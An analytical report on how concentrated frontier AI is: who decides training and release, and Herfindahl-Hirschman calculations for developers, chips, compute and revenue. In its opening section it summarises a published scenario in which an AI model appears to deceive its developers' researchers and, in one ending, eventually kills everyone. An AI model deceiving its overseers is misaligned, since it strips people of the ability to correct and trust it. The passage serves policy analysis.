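# How few people decide the course of frontier AI? The evidence and its limits

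## What it means for a few people to decide frontier AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Frontier developers are the organisations that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many accounts of where AI is heading rest on the claim that a small number of insiders make the choices that set the course of frontier AI. An insider here is a person with a direct say over training, release or security at a frontier developer, or over government action towards it. A chief executive who can postpone a release is an insider, and so is a president who can put a frontier developer under government supervision. An engineer who writes training code usually is not, and neither is a legislator who hears about a model after its release.

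If a few dozen people set the course of frontier AI, it makes sense to study their views and disagreements, and to try to persuade them or bind them with rules. But if they mostly go along with what competitors, investors, staff and governments push them to do, then insider focus, the habit of describing AI's future as the result of a few insiders' choices, will lead people to look for influence in the wrong place.

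### The claim in a scenario and in the industry

The claim is easiest to see in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses its own models to speed up its research. In January 2027 it keeps a dangerous new model, Agent-2, in-house. The only people who know the model's full abilities are the team around it, OpenBrain's leadership and security staff, a few dozen US officials and a number of Chinese spies.

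By autumn in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a new model called Agent-4 appears to be deceiving OpenBrain's researchers, and the company must either continue with it or return to a weaker model. A joint committee of company leaders and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. Two changed votes would have reversed the decision, and in the ending where OpenBrain races on, its AI eventually kills everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee eventually has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, and all of them must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals.

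Outsiders still have a lot of influence in this story. The public learns of Agent-4 only because a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. Employee protests deter the White House from replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, and the 6–4 vote results from public pressure and the members' own fears.

The scenario is evidence of how some well-informed people picture these decisions, not of how the decisions would go. The writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. Such exercises usually cast each player as an important actor, so the resulting story was likely to include such actors. The writers also don't treat the concentration of power as fixed. Axios reported that in July 2026 the same group proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, in part by spreading power across more companies and countries.

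Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, voiced a similar worry at least three times in 2026. In OpenAI's *Our principles*, from April, he wrote that future power could lie with "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" or, in a decentralised way, with people. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared control by a handful of companies or people, and that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future." Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took part of the interview as a dig at Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants governments to have more power over dangerous models. Altman argued that people frightened of AI escaping control will trade liberty for safety and so cause the concentration of power. In September he named concentration of power and loss of control over AI as the two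 dangers that could derail AI progress, according to Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes a "permissioned frontier" in his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He argues that universities can hardly reach the systems that grew out of their own research, and that anyone who wants to work at the frontier increasingly needs the consent of "a few individuals" inside a handful of private firms. In his view, safety comes from many researchers finding each other's mistakes, so closing the frontier in the name of safety defeats the purpose.

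Both men have something to gain from the argument. Altman runs OpenAI, one of the handful of companies at the frontier, which keeps its strongest models closed. Konwinski wants public and philanthropic money for a research commons with frontier-scale computing power. That doesn't make them wrong, but neither counts the people who decide or specifies what they decide.

### From research to release

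Deciding frontier AI involves more than one act, because somebody makes choices at each step a model passes through.

Research teams run many small experiments to find methods that get more capability out of the same compute, the computing capacity of AI chips. Compute is scarce, so somebody has to divide it among experiments, training the next large model and serving paying customers. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain gives 25% of its compute to experiments and another 6% to AI systems that write and test code by June 2027. A split like that shapes a company's direction as much as any product launch, and hardly anyone outside the company sees it.

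The developer then commits to a training run. In pretraining, a large neural network learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The AI Futures Project puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Konwinski puts the total cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. To make the model usable, the developer trains it further to follow instructions, to keep to a written specification of good behaviour, and to complete long tasks, with a reward signal for success.

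Testing overlaps with this later training. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, check whether the model can do things like find security holes or help with a biological weapon, and how it behaves when it has a chance to cheat. A developer may have a frontier safety framework, a published set of rules on which tests and safeguards are required before training, internal use or release. The timing of these tests matters. In the scenario *AI 2027*, outside evaluators receive a model one week before its release, and the release goes ahead even though their early results suggest that the model is extremely dangerous.

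Internal deployment, a company's own use of a model, often begins before release and can continue even if the model is never released. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain benefits from Agent-2 without selling it, because thousands of copies are already working on the next model. Whoever approves internal use may therefore decide more than whoever approves the launch.

Release usually means customers send requests to a model running on machines the developer controls. The developer can still change the model, refuse some users, or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer gives up that power for good. Because of updates, training and use also overlap. The AI Futures Project remarks that "finishes training" is a bit of a misnomer, since developers keep retraining models they already use.

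### Four kinds of concentration

People who call frontier AI concentrated may mean any of four things. The first is that few organisations have the skill and means to train a frontier model. The second is that few people or organisations own the inputs, chiefly chips, data centres and money. The third is that few hold control rights, the legal power to elect directors, pass shareholder resolutions or veto a company's actions. The fourth is that few people actually decide whether a training run starts or a model is released.

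Any of these can be true while the others are false. If twenty developers rent all their chips from two cloud companies, many companies build AI but only two own the chips. In a developer with a million small shareholders, nobody holds much of the vote, but the chief executive can settle every release alone because scattered shareholders rarely act together and hear about a release when everyone else does. A founder with most of the votes might leave releases to a committee of twelve and never overrule it. One person then holds the control rights while twelve people make the decisions, for as long as the founder allows it.

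A few people can also hold a decision without having much freedom in making it. In *AI 2027*, the case against pausing Agent-4 is that the leading Chinese company is two months behind. If every chief executive reasons that way, each will feel unable to decide differently, and one could fairly say that competition determines the outcome rather than the executives. Defenders of insider focus answer that the 6–4 vote went the other way under the same pressure. But that vote is fictional, and how much freedom real executives have must be judged from their record.

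The distinction also helps in assessing remedies. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman contrasts a few powerful companies with universal access to powerful AI, leaving out the possibility of many competing providers. His first principle also covers decisions, but access is the main theme. A billion people could use a model every day without changing the number of builders, owners, vote-holders and choosers behind it. Konwinski's commons would bring in more researchers and perhaps another builder, though he concedes that it could not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories. Spreading power across more companies and countries, as the AI Futures Project now wants, would add builders and probably owners, but would not by itself change how many people decide inside each company.

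### Three questions for any decision

For a particular decision, it is more useful to ask who makes it, who can stop it, and who knows about it in time to act than to ask only who "decides."

The person who formally approves a decision may not be the one who made it. A board may approve a release that a research director settled weeks earlier, and a chief executive may sign whatever the safety team recommends. The people who decided are those who would have changed the outcome by holding a different opinion.

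People may be able to stop a decision without having any part in making it. Directors, large investors, courts, regulators and chip suppliers may be able to block one, and so may employees if enough of them refuse to work. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain briefs the executive branch early on because it is "basically the only actor that can stop them". The White House later considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down after employees protest, although no contract gave employees the power to block the decision.

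The power to stop something is of little use to a person who finds out afterwards. In the scenario, OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement defines deployment as external deployment only. OpenBrain can therefore put Agent-3 to work internally without breaking the agreement, and the British government does not know about it.

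Konwinski describes a policy that Anthropic adopted on its own, under which its product could give worse responses to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic did not tell the affected users when it altered the model's behaviour for them, so they could not easily have known. Researchers criticised the policy publicly, and Anthropic reversed it. Outsiders could stop the decision once they knew of it, which suggests that their main obstacle in this case was not knowing. Konwinski is more critical, arguing that Anthropic's real error was to assume the decision was its own to make.

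Outsiders can have more power over a decision that fewer people make. For example, they have more power over a release that one executive decides, after a month's public notice and subject to a regulator's veto, than over a release that twenty people approve in secret.

### Counting firms: the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

For the number of builders and owners there is a standard measure. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) takes each firm's share of a market as a fraction, squares it, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

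HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US merger guidelines, squares percentages instead, which gives the same number. A market with a single firm scores 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40% of the market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

If four firms each have a 25% share, the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal firms, here four. This is most useful when the firms are unequal. With shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, and 10,000 / 3,000 is about 3.3. The market has four firms but is as concentrated as one with about 3.3 equal firms.

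US authorities call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index exceeds 1,800. Five equal firms give an index of 2,000, which is above the threshold, and six give 1,667, which is below it. The threshold was 1,800 from 1982 until 2010, when the agencies raised it to 2,500, and they returned it to 1,800 in 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Four equal firms give an index of 2,500, which exceeds the present threshold but would not have exceeded the 2010 one. The threshold is meant to help officials decide which mergers to presume illegal, for which they also require that the merger raise the index by more than 100 points, and not to test who holds power.

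Applying the index to frontier AI first requires deciding which shares to count, since revenue, users and compute can give quite different values. The Department of Justice also allows a simpler method, counting the significant competitors, where shares are hard to measure or a wide gap separates the leaders from the rest. Neither method measures how many people make the decisions inside each company. In a market of six equal developers, each with a thirty-member committee that decides on releases, a merger of two would raise the index from 1,667 to 2,222 and make the market highly concentrated. If one of the six instead gave its committee's job to a single executive, twenty-nine fewer people would decide on releases, but the index would not change.

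## How many developers are at the frontier

Estimates of the number of frontier developers range from two to about twenty, depending mostly on how people define "frontier". Only two or three developers qualify if they must have the best current model or earn a large part of the industry's revenue, but many more qualify if they only have to release models that appear on a list of "frontier" systems.

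### Concentration along the supply chain

The highest count comes from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for the steps of making and running an AI model, from refining metals to answering users. The index provides a common scale for concentration, which specialists in minerals, chips and AI models each measure in their own units.

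For developers, Akimitsu counted the models that the research group Epoch AI lists as frontier models, 164 of them in 2025. For use, the study takes each company's 20 July 2026 share on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Cloud and chip figures come mostly from market analysts, and mining figures from the US Geological Survey. Akimitsu labels every number as measured, derived, modelled or a proxy, and the data and code are public.

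Two conventions keep the index from overstating concentration. First, when a source lumps small participants together, Akimitsu counts them in the market total but doesn't square their combined share. For example, TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and logic into a working AI chip. Squaring 90 gives 8,100, and the other 10% adds nothing, though the true value would be 8,200 if a single rival held all of it. Second, Akimitsu uses the source's published figure as the market total, or the sum of the listed participants if that is larger, so that no share can exceed 100%.

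| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equal firms with the same index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, by frontier models released in 2025 | not given | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter | 19% (one company) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing, by revenue | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
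| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium production, by country | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1 |

The first three rows fall below the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market, and everything further up the supply chain is above it. For AI chips themselves, Akimitsu gives only the market share of one company, which sells about 86% of them.

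Akimitsu argues that public debate about competition in AI therefore focuses on the least concentrated part of the chain. The most concentrated parts are under foreign or state control, so American merger review can't reach them. Losing the supply of an input from these parts can also do more damage than a rise in its price. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by about θ%. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip, so even a steep price rise would have little effect, but losing the supply altogether could stop production. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

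A sole supplier such as ASML, or a government that controls one, can stop much of frontier AI development, but it does not help choose what developers train or release.

The developers look far more concentrated when grouped by country. Akimitsu's index by nationality rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which together contribute about 4,040 points to that year's index. The 2026 value is less reliable, as Akimitsu acknowledges, because it covers only 23 models through July. Only a split of 16 models from one country, 6 from another and 1 from a third produces 5,539. If two of the 16 had come from the second country instead, the index would be about 4,930.

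### Why a low index for models doesn't settle the matter

An index of 490 is what you would get from twenty equally productive developers. But it measures how many organisations release notable models, and most of those models were never close to the best, so it is compatible with the claim that a handful of companies build frontier AI.

Epoch AI keeps a second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Decoder, the top place on it changed hands 17 times between early 2024 and mid-2026. Akimitsu's list has about 355 models for roughly that period, so around one in twenty was ever the highest-scoring model. A model can be near the frontier without leading, but a list with 164 models a year could include many that were not close to it.

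Counting releases also favours companies that release often. Alibaba released six Qwen models between February and May 2026, which Epoch AI scored between 144 and 153, while OpenAI's best model reached 161 in April. Epoch AI uses a much shorter list when it tracks companies instead of models. Its *AI Companies Documentation* lists seven, but Epoch AI has no formal criteria for choosing them and leaves out Alibaba for lack of data.

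The OpenRouter figure has a different weakness: it covers only software makers who choose to send requests through one service, so it misses people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies that buy access under contract. Akimitsu calls it a proxy and a snapshot. Chinese developers had about 66% of activity there in July 2026, but in October Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. The fund manager Evli notes the same mismatch, with revenue of only around a billion dollars for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Cheap models can account for many requests but very little revenue, and OpenRouter's data leave out the large contracts.

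### Who has led over the past year

Epoch AI gives harder benchmarks more weight in the ECI and sets the scale so that OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. At the start of December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models with a score of 153.4. OpenAI passed it on 11 December with GPT-5.2 Pro. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model, scoring 155.6 and 155.9 respectively. OpenAI moved ahead in March and again in April, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 drew practically level in June.

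Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the two companies shared first place in October, with scores of 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By 26 November OpenAI had drawn level again at about 174, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*, who called the frontier "a two-horse race".

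Google and some smaller contenders do better on other benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in late October on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, according to Linford's *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests* (2026). Less than three weeks later it was third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a test with 206 tasks from eleven fields such as chip design and finance, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues introduced in November in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026).

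The top scores are closest on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, where models produce documents and other deliverables. Among models released by October 2026, the top three came from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. They were within ten points of each other on Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, and each rating had a margin of error of about 25 points. A ten-point difference means the higher-rated model should win about 51% of direct comparisons.

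Anthropic, OpenAI or Google held first place on the two general indexes at each of these dates, but the top three can differ for particular kinds of work. Leads are also short. The median stay at the top of the ECI since early 2024 was about seven weeks, though in some of the changes one OpenAI model replaced another. If the leading company alone held back a model, its rivals would probably offer something as good within months.

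### How many months separate them

Gaps in ECI scores can also be roughly converted into time. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point gap equals about 26 days. The table applies that rate to the leading models of nine developers in June 2026.

| Developer | Model | ECI | Months behind the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
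| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | less than 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 |

A limit of three months gives two frontier developers in June, six months gives four, and a year gives all nine. None of these limits is obviously right, and the scores are too uncertain to be sure which developers fall within each. Epoch AI's range is 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 153 to 163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the five-month gap between them could be much shorter. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, and suspects that makers of open-weight models do it more.

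The order changes quickly too. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind the leaders, or less than three months. Three weeks later Claude Fable 5.2 was eight points ahead of it, which is about seven months at the same rate, though by then Google had a newer model. And in August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) had Grok 4.6 about even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, when xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta had been last of the nine in June. (Axios credits the newer Grok to SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies.)

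Chinese developers have been more consistently behind. According to Epoch AI, every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes this gap as almost closed. It relies partly on Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, and voters can like two models' answers about equally even when the models still differ on hard tasks.

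Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for about two years. But if AI systems start to speed up AI research greatly, and so help build better AI systems, the same gap would contain much more progress. The leader could then end up with far more capable models than everyone else, which Cotra considers quite likely if this feedback loop is fast. If Cotra is right, today's close race isn't good evidence of how many frontier developers there will be in a few years.

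### How revenue divides

Revenue is more concentrated than model releases, but how much more depends on which companies count as part of the market. Most of the revenue figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year.

A narrow version covers 34 AI startups that were together earning nearly $80 billion a year in mid-2026. The Decoder reported that Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of it, and MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* gave Anthropic about half, which leaves OpenAI with about 39%. The sum of their squared shares (50² + 39²) is about 4,020, more than twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The other 32 companies share 11%, which adds only a few points if they are similar in size.

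Adding Chinese competitors makes little difference to the index. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic at $65 billion and OpenAI at over $40 billion in August. If the six leading Chinese firms together earn a tenth of that total, Anthropic's share is roughly 56%, OpenAI's is 35% and the Chinese firms' is 9%, and the index is about 4,400.

Neither calculation includes Google, Meta or SpaceX, which earn most of their money elsewhere. You and Bye also cite an estimate of almost $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market. Anthropic has about 33% of that total and OpenAI 20%, which together contribute about 1,460 points to the index. The full index depends on how the other $95 billion is divided. If it is spread among many small firms, the index stays below 1,800. One other company with about $37 billion would push it past that threshold, and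 a single company with all $95 billion would bring it to about 3,700. Google is the obvious candidate for a large share, but its model revenue is hard to isolate. For 2024, Epoch AI had to estimate it by comparing Gemini's web and app traffic with that of ChatGPT and Claude.

These sums assume that companies' run rates are comparable, but they are only roughly so. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, and that OpenAI must pass 20% to Microsoft through 2030. The wide estimate may also count some money twice, once when a customer pays for an app and again when the app's maker pays for the model behind it. That would make the two leaders' shares look smaller than they are. Anthropic has grown since August, reaching a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October, according to a regulatory filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate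 Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The same filing includes a warning that growth may slow, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

### Where the researchers are

We lack good data on how concentrated talent is. Epoch AI collects staff numbers but cautions against comparing them closely. Many of OpenAI's employees do support work, for example, while people doing the same work at Google may not be counted as AI staff. Epoch AI also archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements every day. These could help to show whom the two companies want to hire, but not how many of the world's leading researchers they already employ.

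### Has the leading group grown?

The number of companies at the very top has grown from one in 2023 to two or three now. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. OpenAI and Anthropic now trade first place, and Google is sometimes level with them.

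Revenue has followed a similar path. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $1 billion, out of $6.5 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. A concentration index for the two companies would have been about 7,400. By August 2026, OpenAI had lost its dominance to this one rival, and the index was about 5,300, close to the minimum of 5,000 for two companies.

Meta and SpaceX were behind them, and Axios described both as returning in August 2026 after a long time in the second tier. DeepSeek and Moonshot were within a year of the frontier by June 2026, though neither was among the companies that Epoch AI estimated to have sizeable model revenue in 2024.

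Developers that have dropped out of the frontier are harder to identify, because a developer that falls behind usually keeps selling something. The closest thing to a test case is China's "six little dragons" (MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, Stepfun, Baichuan and 01.AI), the startups that led the country's AI push before DeepSeek's success. Osawa described their struggles after that success in *DeepSeek's Success Contrasts With China AI Startups' Struggles*. Of the six, only Moonshot and Zhipu are among the nine developers above.

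The number of developers near the top has grown since 2023, though the newcomers with the strongest recent gains, Meta and SpaceX, already had very large companies behind them. Some economists expect the group to shrink. Akimitsu cites Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who argue that economies of scale in compute, data and talent push the market for large AI models towards concentration.

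## Who controls the computing power and the money

Frontier models take enormous amounts of compute to train and run, but the companies that own most of the world's AI chips mostly don't build the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, largely from cloud companies, including Google, one of their main rivals.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It starts with the sales that chip vendors such as Nvidia and AMD report, then assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Google, the biggest owner, had about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the 20 million sold by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use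 most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the peak capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Meta had about 2.3 million.

We can bound the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for owners from these figures. Google contributes 25² = 625 points and Meta about 130. The other three hyperscalers share about 35%, which adds 400 points if their shares are equal and about 700 if one is almost as big as Google. The index is then between about 1,150 and 1,500, plus a little for smaller owners. That is below the US threshold of 1,800 and close to Akimitsu's 1,410 for cloud revenue.

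Epoch AI uses the term "owner" loosely, without a strict legal test. It warns that outside investors hold part of some data centres it credits to a technology company, and that other data centres serve as collateral for loans. It also leaves out chips smuggled into China. Owners also use their chips differently. Oracle mostly rents them out, while Meta has no cloud business and uses its chips for AI research and for choosing which posts and adverts people see. Google does all of these things, so owning a quarter of the world's compute doesn't mean that its AI lab, Google DeepMind, can train models on a quarter of it.

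### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute the five developers with the most compute had at the end of 2025. The estimates include all rented and owned compute for research, training and inference (running a trained model to answer users).

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
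| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The quality of the evidence varies a lot. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total capacity over time, which was 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling at the time and using the approximate power each type draws once installed in a server. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts also includes cooling and other overheads, in which case OpenAI has fewer chips. As a check, it also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and got 1.64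 million chips.

Epoch AI based its estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI multiplied that figure by about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic having about three quarters of OpenAI's power. Epoch AI suggests that much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, or that its chips, many of them Amazon's Trainium, were cheaper.

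Google DeepMind's figure depends on how Google divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which about 69%, or 3.42 million, were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of this compute goes to the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half. Together these shares come to 46% of the running total, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The two guesses account for much of the wide range in the table.

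Meta's estimate has the same problem, because no outsider knows how many of its chips are used to recommend adverts. Epoch AI assumes about half are, an assumption it calls "pretty rough". SpaceXAI's estimate is the best supported, because SpaceX has published chip counts for its Colossus data centres in Memphis. Epoch AI's documentation now puts it at 635,000, slightly more than the table does.

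The order of the five is partly uncertain. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could easily be in the opposite order, but Epoch AI is almost sure that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. H100-equivalents are also an imperfect unit because they measure peak arithmetic performance. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A developer with newer chips may therefore be able to serve far more users than one with older chips and the same number of H100-equivalents.

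### Two indexes from the same estimates

The five developers had 6.13 million H100-equivalents between them. If they are the whole market, their shares are 28.4%, 25.8%, 19.4%, 16.3% and 10.0%, and the index is

809 + 668 + 377 + 264 + 101 ≈ 2,220,

which equals 4.5 firms of the same size. Any market of five firms exceeds the 1,800 threshold, so it's more informative that 2,220 is close to 2,000, the lowest value five firms can have. The compute of the five was fairly evenly spread, and that holds across most of the uncertainty. At the top of Google DeepMind's range the index rises to about 2,450, and at the bottom it stays around 2,220.

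The result is very different if the market is all the AI compute in the world. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to get from sale to use. The five developers then hold about 38%, and their squared shares add up to only about 325. If that takes six months, about 12 million were operating, the five hold 51%, and their squared shares add up to about 580. A complete index would also need the shares of everyone else, which nobody has estimated.

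The figure of 2,220 measures how evenly compute is spread among the companies most likely to train the next leading model, not whether a sixth company could join them. The world total is a better guide to that. Others held about 10 million H100-equivalents, and a newcomer would need only about 6% of them to match SpaceXAI. But most of those chips were already in use. Epoch AI thinks they were running advertising systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and AI for biology, robotics and images. A newcomer would have to outbid those users or wait for new chips, so an index contribution of 325 is weak evidence that entry is easy.

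### What has changed in 2026

Epoch AI hasn't published newer estimates for all five, but spending figures suggest that Anthropic has nearly caught up with OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is a rate of almost $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend about $50 billion in 2026. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap is proportionally much smaller than in 2025, when Anthropic spent $6.8 billion and OpenAI spent $16.3 billion.

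SpaceX's data centres had grown to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100 chips by mid-2026, but the company has started renting some of that capacity to competitors. Epoch AI estimates that this left about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, before a further rental to Google due to start in October.

### Could two developers end up with most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI worked out what would happen if they kept growing faster than everyone else. In its illustration, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third a year:

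share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The developers' share of the world's compute doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84% after five. Epoch AI calls this a "naïve illustration", and small changes in the growth rates change the result a lot. The 4× annual growth for the developers is based on OpenAI, which quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. Two other rates could be used for the world total. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that it had grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. But You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the compute sold each quarter had grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total will also slow towards 2.5×, because recent chips will make up most of it.

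| World growth per year | Years for the share to double from 20% | Share after three years | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.5 | 82% | over 100%, so impossible |
| 3× | 2.4 | 47% | 84% |
| 3.3× | 3.6 | 36% | 52% |

The impossible entry shows that the trend must break at some point. If the two developers used nearly all the world's compute, their compute could grow only as fast as the world total. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks the economy could support this only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

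The trend could also break much earlier. OpenAI forecasts a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power would grow about 2.5× a year, down from 3×, and its compute perhaps 3.3×. If the world total triples each year, OpenAI's share would then take six or seven years to double. Google and Meta may also keep their chips for their own labs and advertising systems, and demand for open-weight models may absorb some of the remaining compute.

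Other factors could speed it up. If four or five developers all grow at the pace in the illustration, they would reach 100% sooner. The five in the table, starting from 38%, would get there in a little over three years. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has also been growing fast enough to pay for more chips. Their combined revenue rose from $30 billion a year to $105 billion between January and August 2026, according to You and Bye.

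Even if the two developers used 80% of the compute, other companies would still own nearly all of that share unless the developers bought their own chips.

### The money behind the chips

Hyperscalers pay for most of the construction. The five hyperscalers expected their capital expenditures to total about $700 billion in 2026, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper published by Vanderbilt University. Epoch AI puts total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, and says that this spending now consumes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the build-out.

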